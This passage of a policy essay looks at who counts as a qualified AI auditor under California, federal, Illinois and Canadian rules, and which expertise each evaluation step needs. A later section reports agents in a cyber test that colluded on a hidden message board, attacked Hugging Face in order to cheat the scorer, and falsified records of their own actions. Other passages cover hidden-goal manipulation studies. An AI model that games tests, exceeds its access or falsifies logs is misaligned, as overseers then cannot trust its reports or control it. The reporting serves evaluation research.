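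Bauer-Kahan's original bill, from February 2025, would have made auditors publish more about what they could do. They would have had to list the types of AI systems they were "qualified to audit", and could have added any qualifications, certifications or accreditations they wished. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405 Compare Versions* (2025) shows that the version of 3 April 2025 instead asked for the types of systems they were "enrolling to audit". It also removed the mention of "qualifications" and required auditors to disclose their certifications and the bodies that issued them.

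The amendment replaced a claim of competence with a statement of intent. A rival or dissatisfied client could have disputed an auditor's public claim to be qualified to audit hiring software, whereas "enrolling to audit" commits the auditor to very little. There was still a reasonable case for the change, because the state had no means of checking these claims, and readers who saw "qualified" on a government website might have assumed that it had.

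Later amendments removed the list of system types. They also dropped the names of the certifying bodies and a requirement that the operating procedure be detailed enough for a third party to judge whether audits met industry standards. A hospital that wants a diagnostic tool checked will be able to look up which laws an auditor works under and read the auditor's description of itself. The hospital won't learn whether the auditor has ever examined medical software unless the auditor chooses to say so in that description.

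The register will also leave out many of the people who test models. A "covered" audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law, which is work for a systems auditor. A virologist and a model tester who try to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot are probably not conducting a covered audit, so they would not have to register or meet the standard for teams. Their work might be covered if the developer hired them to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish such a framework and comply with it.

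### What the law excuses accountants from

AB 1405 makes an exception for accountants whom California has licensed or authorised to practise, and for accounting firms with a state permit. Under the operative text, the exception applies to the report that accountants write for the client and to their standards of conduct. They must still give the agency the same information as everyone else, although the summary printed above the bill describes the exception as covering some of these reporting duties.

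| Duty under AB 1405 | Other auditors | Accountants who follow their profession's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Register, pay the fee, disclose certifications and procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist | Yes | Yes |
| Include six listed items in the audit report | Yes | Treated as complying, if the report addresses the required subject matter |
| Meet the law's standards of independence and competence | Yes | Treated as complying in attestation and assurance work |
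| Keep records for ten years and respect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Face investigation of suspected violations | By the Government Operations Agency | By the California Board of Accountancy, which reports back to the agency |

The exception applies only while the accountant complies with California's accountancy law and with the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The code covers "professional competence", so an accounting firm that examined biological safeguards without consulting a biologist might breach it and lose the exception. A practical argument for treating accountants differently is that they already hold a licence they can lose, and that a second set of rules on matters such as conflicts of interest would add cost without much benefit.

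The weakness is that the Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, would decide whether an accountant is competent. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further standards of competence for auditors, and the exception covers those too. If in 2030 the agency required a biologist on every audit of biological safeguards, the model tester's company would have to find one, but an accounting firm could reply that it had satisfied its own profession's rules. If the agency disagreed, the case would go to the Board, which has no particular reason to know what such an audit involves. AB 1405 therefore requires most auditors to have whatever expertise the audit needs, but lets accountants rely on a licence and their profession's own standards instead.

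### Earlier deadlines and a proposal for licences

The two statutes gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing them, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which moved the deadlines to 1 May 2027 for the criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register. The law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both new dates for the register, but the order gives only the December one. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029, because the order changes only the agency's deadlines.

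The order also requested recommendations on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside large developers' laboratories and whether to have IVOs verify that a "kill switch" for advanced models keeps working. Checking a shutdown mechanism is an engineering task, while evaluating the models could involve any subject in which they might be dangerous.

The state published the recommendations on 18 November 2026 as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The technology executive Jason Goldman and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them as outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence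 of any that failed to maintain "sufficient independence or technical expertise", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Losing a licence would hurt an IVO much more if developers had to hire IVOs. But neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters article mentions separate licences, or separate tests of expertise, for different hazards. The proposal is limited to catastrophic risk, which state law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths in a single event. That still includes both engineered viruses and cyberattacks, and experts on one know little about the other.

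The experts argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. This is plausible for administration, such as a licensing office and rules on access, but less so for expertise. A team that tests whether models give help with pathogens would have to start again to study a chatbot's effect on depressed teenagers.

Another recommendation is that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. This is meant to keep auditors independent, but it could also help match their expertise to the hazard, because an official who knew enough to choose well could send a biology team to evaluate a biological hazard.

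None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will then decide what to sign. In the statement CalMatters quoted, he promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which leaves his view on licences unclear.

### Congress and the other states

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would direct a federal under secretary to license and oversee IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry and "technical qualifications", according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Rules due within 180 days would supply the details. The phrase "technical qualifications" has the same ambiguity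 as California's "technical expertise".

The federal IVO would have a harder job than a Californian compliance auditor. It would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Judging protocols meant to prevent a biological attack takes knowledge of biological attacks as well as auditing skill, so vague wording about qualifications matters more for the federal role.

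The bill has not advanced far. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was still before Congress in mid-September, when OpenAI endorsed its provision on audits without supporting the whole bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and so speeds up the other dangers. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework would require at least one "qualified independent evaluator" and suggests that governments explore a licensing system. It leaves open whether one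 organisation could cover all the listed risks. A government could easily turn Amodei's list into four kinds of licence, though the framework doesn't propose that.

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by the Assembly committee. American accountants call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards", so an accounting firm will know the phrase, though a virologist probably won't. The bill sets no separate requirement for what auditors must know about AI or its dangers.

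The Illinois bill does require the audit report to list everyone involved in the work and to explain the method. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the report, so they could look up the names and see whether anyone on the team had studied biology. The public would find this harder to check, because developers need only publish a high-level summary of the findings. Illinois legislators passed the bill in spring 2026, and by July Governor J.B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described SB 53 as having inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York.

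Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Unlike New York City's law on hiring software, the act doesn't require companies to commission an audit, so it doesn't need to define a qualified auditor. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in June 2025, proposed a yearly outside audit of large developers.

Two California bills that were moving through the legislature in July 2026, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have the Attorney General set professional standards for the people who audit companion chatbots each year. Standards for one type of product could specify expertise far more precisely than SB 813 does, for example by requiring someone who understands self-harm in adolescents. But each new type of product might need its own standards, and a firm that audited several types would have to meet them all.

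### Canada's list of reviewers

Canada has had a list of eligible reviewers since 2019, in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. A department first rates the likely impact of its system on a scale from I to IV. Above the lowest level, it has to obtain a peer review from people on the list:

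- qualified experts from government institutions;
- qualified faculty members of universities and colleges;
- qualified researchers from a relevant non-governmental organisation;
- contractors with a relevant specialisation;
- an advisory board specified by the Treasury Board Secretariat, the department responsible for the directive.

Levels II and III require one reviewer, and level IV requires two. The department can also meet the requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

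Most of the directive's categories are employers, and the department must still judge whether a particular professor is "qualified" to review a visa system, much as SB 813 leaves the agency to judge what is "sufficient". A professor of medieval history, for example, is on a faculty but presumably isn't qualified. A visa system could also go wrong through bad statistics or a misreading of immigration law, and the list doesn't guarantee that the reviewers know both subjects. A single reviewer may know only one, and even at level IV both reviewers could be statisticians.

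Academics and charities are clearly eligible under the list. A professor working alone, who might struggle with the EU Code's security requirements, could review a Canadian system without setting up a company. The department's task is also easier than that of an American agency writing rules for general-purpose chatbots, because the department knows which decision the software will make. It usually employs people who have made the same decision by hand and can ask them what a reviewer would need to know.

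## Which hazards need knowledge of a particular subject?

If a rule requires "necessary" or "relevant" expertise, someone still has to work out what expertise each hazard needs. This isn't easy, because hazards don't divide neatly into universal ones, which any good tester can find, and domain-bound ones, which need a subject expert. A universal hazard can arise in any use of an AI system and looks much the same across subjects. An agent that opens a folder it wasn't given access to has exceeded its permissions whether the folder holds flight bookings or gene sequences. An evaluator can recognise or grade a domain-bound hazard only with knowledge of a particular subject. For example, most people couldn't tell a workable protocol for growing a dangerous virus from an unworkable one.

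METR's way of grading agents' misbehaviour supports the idea that some hazards are universal. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection. Breaking out of a restricted test environment counts as overreach, and erasing evidence counts as deceptive. Neither scale is specific to a subject, so the same person could apply both to an agent that works for a chemist and to one that works for a tax adviser.

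The evaluator has to know what the user intended. A hospital might let an agent update patients' records without saying that it must not change drug doses, because any nurse would know that. An evaluator who doesn't know it will see a changed dose in the log and mistake it for a permitted update.

### Five steps and six hazards

An evaluation has at least five steps. Evaluators describe how harm could occur, design a test, elicit the model's ability, judge the output, and judge how severe the harm would be. The vocabulary varies by profession. The European Commission's Code calls the first step "risk modelling", and its glossary explains that the more common term, "threat modelling", already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

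The table gives the main knowledge that each step needs for six hazards.

| Hazard | Describing the harm | Designing the test | Eliciting the ability | Judging the output | Judging severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Biology; past attacks | Laboratory experience | AI testing; some biology | Laboratory experience | Biology; public health; knowledge of attackers |
| Cyber offence | Security | Security | AI testing; security | Often none, if software can check the result | Security; the industry under attack |
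| Loss of control | AI research | AI research | AI testing | Experience with agents' logs | AI research; the setting where the agent works |
| Manipulation | Psychology; politics | Experiments on people | AI testing | Statistics | The topic and the country |
| Discrimination | Law; the experience of affected groups | Statistics; law | AI testing; languages | Statistics; language and culture | Law; the sector, such as lending |
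| Mental-health harm | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge | AI testing; skill at playing a patient | Clinical knowledge | Clinical knowledge |

AI testing appears in the elicitation column for every hazard, but the knowledge in the first and last columns differs by hazard. A model tester is therefore useful on almost any evaluation, but nearly all evaluations also need people with other expertise.

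Even a good subject expert can lack the knowledge needed to describe the harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper presenting a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends basing biological threat models on past attempts at bioterrorism as well as on what new technology makes possible.

The design of a test can reduce the need for experts later. *ABC-Bench* prefers checking the agent's output with software to grading by people or other models, because software gives the same score every time. A model tester could run such a test without knowing any biology. The biologist does her work earlier, when she chooses a task that resembles a dangerous one and decides what a correct result looks like. If she chooses badly, the software will repeat her mistake. A practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations red-team generative AI, similarly said that experts from different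 fields have to supply the first problems and principles for automated tools, which have nothing to build on at the start.

Some of those problems are difficult to write from books. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on Meta's tests of one of its models, distinguishes formal knowledge from tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory work depends on. Someone with a good textbook could write questions about formal knowledge, but questions about tacit knowledge need a writer who has done the laboratory work. Meta also used private tests built around harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them, and a biologist is needed to judge whether a stand-in is close enough to the real agent.

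Skill in testing AI matters most in elicitation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that cybersecurity red teams should add AI specialists because AI systems can fail in ways that ordinary software doesn't, partly because they are opaque and show behaviour that nobody programmed. It also describes how the setting can change a tester's job. When cars became self-driving, security testers had to build virtual simulators to test whether an attack on a vehicle's communications could cause a crash.

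### Knowledge that isn't a profession

Judging an output may require knowledge that has no credential, such as a native speaker's knowledge of a language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language independently scored every response, using written guidelines and worked examples. They checked whether responses to requests for harmful instructions gave steps that someone could act on, and whether responses to political manipulation prompts invented statements by real politicians. The researchers didn't trust AI models to judge the responses, because the models understand these languages poorly. The native speakers also disagreed with one another, and adjudication changed 341 scores across the three languages in the study.

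If people testing a model in Yoruba had to be experts in linguistics, a professor who speaks no Yoruba would qualify, and most of the people who could do the testing would not. Rules that require expertise in a technical field have a similar problem. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is still in English, and most company employees who red-team models have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

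Discrimination is especially hard to detect without knowledge of the subject. A tester from outside a group may miss an insult that members would recognise. Discrimination can also occur without offensive language. If a lender's chatbot politely turns down more applicants from one district, a statistician has to find the pattern and a lawyer has to say whether it is unlawful.

### When the experts disagree or fall behind

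Grading severity is harder than separating harmful answers from harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that most biology benchmarks don't distinguish knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe from dual-use research (work that can be used for good or harm), borderline material and harmless facts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that beneficial and harmful uses are often hard to tell apart.

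Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A virologist who grades such a model may be judging work better than her own. She could check an ordinary protocol by trying it in a laboratory, but few laboratories would let her try a dangerous one. Subject knowledge is still necessary, but an expert's grade gives less assurance than it did when models were worse than the people grading them.

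Mental-health harm poses a different problem because qualified people disagree about it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists use the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented users in distress. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the psychiatrists scored between 0.087 and 0.295 across the rating factors. Researchers usually require at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage.

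More careful rating would probably not have resolved the disagreement, because each psychiatrist described a coherent approach to patients in interviews. Some put safety first, while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to culture. The differences were consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A rule requiring a psychiatrist would therefore let the choice of psychiatrist influence the result, and a developer could choose one whose approach suited its chatbot.

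A narrower task may help clinicians agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and their overall agreement was 0.77. This figure is only roughly comparable with the one from Jafari and colleagues, who measured agreement differently and had psychiatrists judge isolated answers rather than whole conversations. Still, the result suggests that clinicians can settle some of their differences while writing the test, before grading begins.

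### Manipulation looks similar everywhere but works differently

The largest test of using a list of tricks to find manipulation in transcripts suggests that a model tester would learn less from this approach than he expected. Manipulation looks like a universal hazard because an appeal to guilt reads much the same in a conversation about pensions as in one about vitamins.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Others read one-sided information cards. The researchers then measured whether participants' beliefs had changed and whether they would act on those beliefs, for example by giving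 up part of their payment.

The researchers also counted the model's use of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They chose these cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. In the public-policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

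But the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. The results also varied by subject. Compared with people who read the cards, people who talked to the model with only a hidden goal were less likely to become more convinced of their existing view in the health experiments, but more likely to in the finance experiments. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers had checked their automated judge only on public policy, so they used it to count cues only there.

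An evaluator can detect an attempt at manipulation in most settings, but needs an experiment to find out whether it works on investors in India. Running that experiment takes expertise in experiments on people and some knowledge of the subject and country. A psychologist who only read the transcripts might do little better than the model tester.

### The same breach in a bank and a hospital

Many hazards are mixed in this way. Suppose an agent is allowed to read records but not change them, and its log shows that it changed one. In any organisation, a model tester could spot the breach by comparing the log with the agent's permissions.

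If the agent changes a customer's postal address at a bank, someone who knows about fraud would ask whether a new bank card is about to go to a stranger. If it changes a dose from micrograms to milligrams in a hospital, the dose becomes a thousand times larger unless somebody notices. The model tester would record one unauthorised edit in each case, and the two incidents could receive the same grades for overreach and deceptiveness. He would need a banker and a pharmacist to tell him which one to report first and whom to call.

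The labels "universal" and "domain-bound" therefore work better for the steps of an evaluation than for whole hazards. Detecting the unauthorised edit doesn't require knowledge of the domain, but judging its severity does. If a rule-maker labelled the whole hazard universal, the team chosen could find every breach but misjudge which were most serious.

### A hundred answers and a hundred logs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about virology, and 10 of them are dangerous. A general tester, such as the model tester from the pathogen example, flags 40 as dangerous, and 6 of those are. A subject expert, the virologist, flags 12, and 9 of those are.

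The general tester catches 6 of the 10 dangers (60%), and the virologist catches 9 (90%). Of the 40 answers the general tester flags, 6 are dangerous (15%), compared with 9 of the 12 the virologist flags (75%). Someone who flagged 40 answers at random would on average catch 4 dangers and be right 10% of the time, so the general tester is only slightly better than chance.

Now suppose the hazard is an agent exceeding its permissions while it analyses virology data. In 10 of 100 logs, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as using a colleague's password to fetch a file. The virologist checks the science, finds it sound and flags only 5 logs, 2 of which contain a breach. The model tester knows what to look for and flags 10 logs, 8 of which contain a breach.

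| Invented example | Flags | Dangers caught, out of 10 | Share of dangers caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology answers: model tester | 40 | 6 | 60% | 15% |
| Virology answers: virologist | 12 | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Agents' logs: model tester | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Agents' logs: virologist | 5 | 2 | 20% | 40% |

Both cases concern virology, so a rule that matched the evaluator to the subject would choose the virologist for both, which would be the wrong choice in one of them.

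Experts are expensive, so a company might have the model tester read all 100 answers and send the virologist only the 40 he flagged. She could remove most of his 34 false alarms, but she would never see the 4 dangerous answers he missed.

False alarms become a bigger problem when dangerous answers are rarer. Suppose the 10 dangerous answers are among 1,000 rather than 100, and both evaluators' error rates stay the same. The virologist still catches 9, but she also flags about 33 harmless answers, so only about 21% of her flags are right. The model tester flags about 380 answers to catch 6, so fewer than 2% of his flags are right, and a developer would have good reason to stop reading his report.

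Counting answers also treats them all as equally dangerous. If the one answer the virologist missed was the most complete protocol of the ten, her 90% score would be little reassurance. Real evaluators may score very differently, and researchers have measured some of their scores.

### A hazard without an old profession

No long-established profession specializes in loss of control. The EU Code makes an allowance for nascent fields, but that can't supply experts who don't exist yet. People have been watching AI agents misbehave on long tasks for only a few years, while doctors have had centuries to learn what a competent doctor needs to know.

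In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the measures against loss of control far less developed than they should be, with most companies describing open research questions instead of working safeguards. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still need to invent parts of risk analysis for advanced AI.

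The same probably applies to evaluators' expertise. A systems auditor can use what she learned about approvals and records in banking, but someone who investigates why an agent deceived its user can draw on much less from other fields.

### A cybersecurity test that needed experts in agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

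This test appeared to need security experts, and it had them. In *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, Doan and Anderson report that Jingxuan He, one of the researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who developed the test, said the team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect this. In the cases he knew of, the cheating had stayed inside the test environment. He now thinks evaluations must account for models that leave the intended route altogether.

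A security specialist can work out how an intruder got in and what it stole. After the attack, OpenAI also needed to know how the agents had reasoned, how they had collaborated, and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. It put these questions to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the extent of the security breach and the quality of the safeguards were outside the agreed scope.

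One finding shows the difference between the two kinds of expertise. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Their recorded reasoning suggests they did this because they believed, wrongly, that an automatic scorer would read the records and fail them for cheating. An investigator used to human intruders would naturally assume that the agents were hiding from the people in charge. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, though records falsified to fool a scorer could also mislead a human reader.

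Security knowledge was still necessary. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. It takes a security specialist to recognise that a task is impossible. To explain why some agents then risked failing their own tasks to help the others, an investigator has to know how developers train agents.

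Even specialists in agents had not foreseen this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls reading that agents were leaving notes for each other and assuming this was a garbled account of something more ordinary. The investigators also had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that METR would not expect from a reasonable human researcher with enough time. One summarised an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators therefore also needed to know when to distrust such a summary, a skill that no list of qualifications would have mentioned.

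The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to determine the motives behind the most serious cases and how training produced those motives. In its assessment of two later models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so those tests had also produced evidence about misalignment.

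### What a fixed list does to a new hazard

A rule-maker listing the expertise required for a cybersecurity test in June 2026 would have written "security", and few people would have objected. An evaluator could then have met the rule without anyone on the team who understood agents. Lists of hazards can also leave out things their writers didn't foresee. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies focused on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyber offence.

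Lists of fields also tend to leave out topics that fall between them. The guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health and other fields, but they also say that audits should examine the incentives inside AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. It is unclear which of the listed experts would do that.

The case for being specific is still strong. CDT (2025), O'Shaughnessy's organisation, accepts that specific assessments can motivate action and make it easier to hold companies to account, but warns against pursuing specificity "at the expense of broader inquiry". The EU Code tries to do both by specifying four risks and requiring developers to consider others, with examples that include public mental health and discrimination. Its open-ended list of possible sources of risk included models "colluding" with other models a year before the agents found their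 message board. People writing such a list can therefore anticipate a new hazard if they are willing to include things that haven't happened yet, but it is harder for them to list experts in that hazard, because there may not be any.

Defenders of fixed lists can reasonably reply that a relevance test also needs somebody who already understands the hazard. In June 2026, an official applying such a test to a cybersecurity evaluation would also have asked for security experts, since almost nobody would have argued that the evaluation needed a specialist in how agents cooperate. A fixed list would have done no worse, and for a familiar hazard it is easier to check than a relevance test.

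A relevance test has an advantage over a fixed list after an unexpected incident, because nobody has to amend it. Once the agents had attacked Hugging Face, "relevant expertise" included knowledge of agents' behaviour, whereas a list containing only "security" would have stayed wrong until legislators or regulators changed it. That delay matters little for hazards like biological misuse, where most of the necessary subjects are old and well known, but for the behaviour of agents it could last several generations of models.

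A rule could combine the two by listing the fields that every team must cover and also requiring the evaluator to bring in other expertise when the results show a need for it. The second duty would need a deadline, because evidence about agents becomes outdated and the agents can tamper with it. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July, 16 days after the period they examined had ended. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had by then taken out of use.

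## Do subject experts find more than other testers?

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that the invented example describes, in which virologists and model testers examine the same chatbot and someone counts the dangers each group finds. A few researchers have asked experts and lay people to grade the same chatbot answers. Grading is only one of the five steps of an evaluation, so these studies can't show who designs better tests or who draws more out of a model. Even less direct evidence comes from experts working without a comparison group, from tests that compare experts with AI models, and from large contests in which success mostly required no subject knowledge.

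### Experts and lay people grading the same answers

In the closest comparison, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare AI answers to 25 questions in their own fields. For each question, the experts chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, then compared the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, so both groups' choices could be compared with its choices.

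| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | about 80% | about 80% |

Two judges choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the psychologists agreed with GPT-4 only a little more often than chance. The lay people agreed with GPT-4 much more often. If each group casts one vote per question, the psychologists differ from GPT-4 on 40% of the questions and the lay people on 20%, so the two groups differ from each other on at least 20%.

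The experts explained their judgments in writing. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like this and tended to rate detailed answers higher, whereas the experts often preferred a shorter answer that a client could follow. Like GPT-4, lay people may favor long, confident answers. In the follow-up study they only had to say which answer was better overall, so their reasons are harder to establish.

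With 25 questions per field, a gap of 20 percentage points is five questions. The researchers had no independent answer key and treated the experts' view as the standard, though the experts differed from one another about a quarter of the time. The study is good evidence that experts and lay people judge differently, but weaker evidence that the experts are right when the two groups disagree.

In a smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, the lay people placed more trust in the answers that the physicians rated as more accurate. Lay opinion would have been a fair guide to accuracy for Gemini but possibly a misleading one for ChatGPT,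 although fifteen raters are too few to settle either pattern.

One problem may be that people without subject knowledge respond to how dangerous a text sounds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzed harm ratings and found that requests with the same dangerous meaning could receive scores 100 points apart when the wording changed. The paper argues that raters may lack the expertise to assess technical material, such as text about nuclear reactors, and suggests having experts review such ratings. Such a review would also show whether experts are less influenced by wording.

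Experts also write different grading criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), specialists in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria that went well beyond the prompt, based on their professional standards and what the imagined user would need. This could matter more than how strictly anyone grades, because graders can miss a chatbot's failure if no criterion covers it.

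Studies of experts alone show that they find many problems. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise led by physicians, who put 222 questions of the kind patients ask to four chatbots and assessed all 888 answers. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, and judged between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. A careful person with no medical training might have caught some of these, since some bad medical advice is obviously bad, but the study doesn't show how many.

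### A test on which models beat the specialists

Biology has better measurements, but they compare experts with AI models rather than with other testers. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. For that reason, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a high score as a sign of knowledge relevant to misuse, not of an ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

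*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the leading model of the time outscored 94% of specialists on questions in their own areas. The paper's own study tested whether a model's help could let people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments do as well as specialists. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some for up to 13 hours. One group could use several leading models from 2025, and the other had only the internet.

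Scores on the virology test look low because of its format. Each question gives 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one and no others. Somebody guessing at six statements would succeed about once in 64 tries. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, experts 22.2%, and novices with AI 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the figures for the same groups were 10.4%, 31.0% and 41.3%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%, but the models alone scored 49.2%.

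The comparison puts the experts at some disadvantage. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or an AI model, while a virologist whose job is to evaluate a chatbot could consult both. The study did not measure how well experts would do with a model's help.

Even so, the results support the worry that a virologist may be grading work better than her own. If she and the model disagree on this kind of question, the model is more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues write that even human experts are approaching the point where they can no longer reliably evaluate models' performance.

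The problem is smaller when experts write the answers in advance. A group of virologists with weeks to debate a question can produce an answer key that none of them could have matched alone in half an hour, and a clerk or a computer program can then mark the model's answers against it. Götting's test still works even though models outscore most of the people who took it. But a key covers only the questions its writers thought of. When an evaluator asks a model an open question about a dangerous pathogen and gets a plan that isn't in any textbook, she has to judge it herself.

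Two findings count against letting the model tester grade the answers with another model's help, even though novices with AI outscored the experts and some of the novices had tested language models before. First, the novices were badly overconfident. When those with AI reported 100% confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time. Second, novices with AI often scored lower than the models did alone, so at times they must have rejected good advice or followed bad advice. A model tester who graded virology answers with AI would also be relying on a system that may make the same mistakes as the one being tested.

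A rule that requires a doctorate or several years of laboratory work can't identify the 6% of specialists who did at least as well as the model. A regulator who wanted only those specialists would have to test candidates, as Götting and colleagues did. Even then, a high score would show that a candidate could answer hard questions, but not necessarily that they could spot a subtle error in someone else's answer.

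### What experts expected in the laboratory

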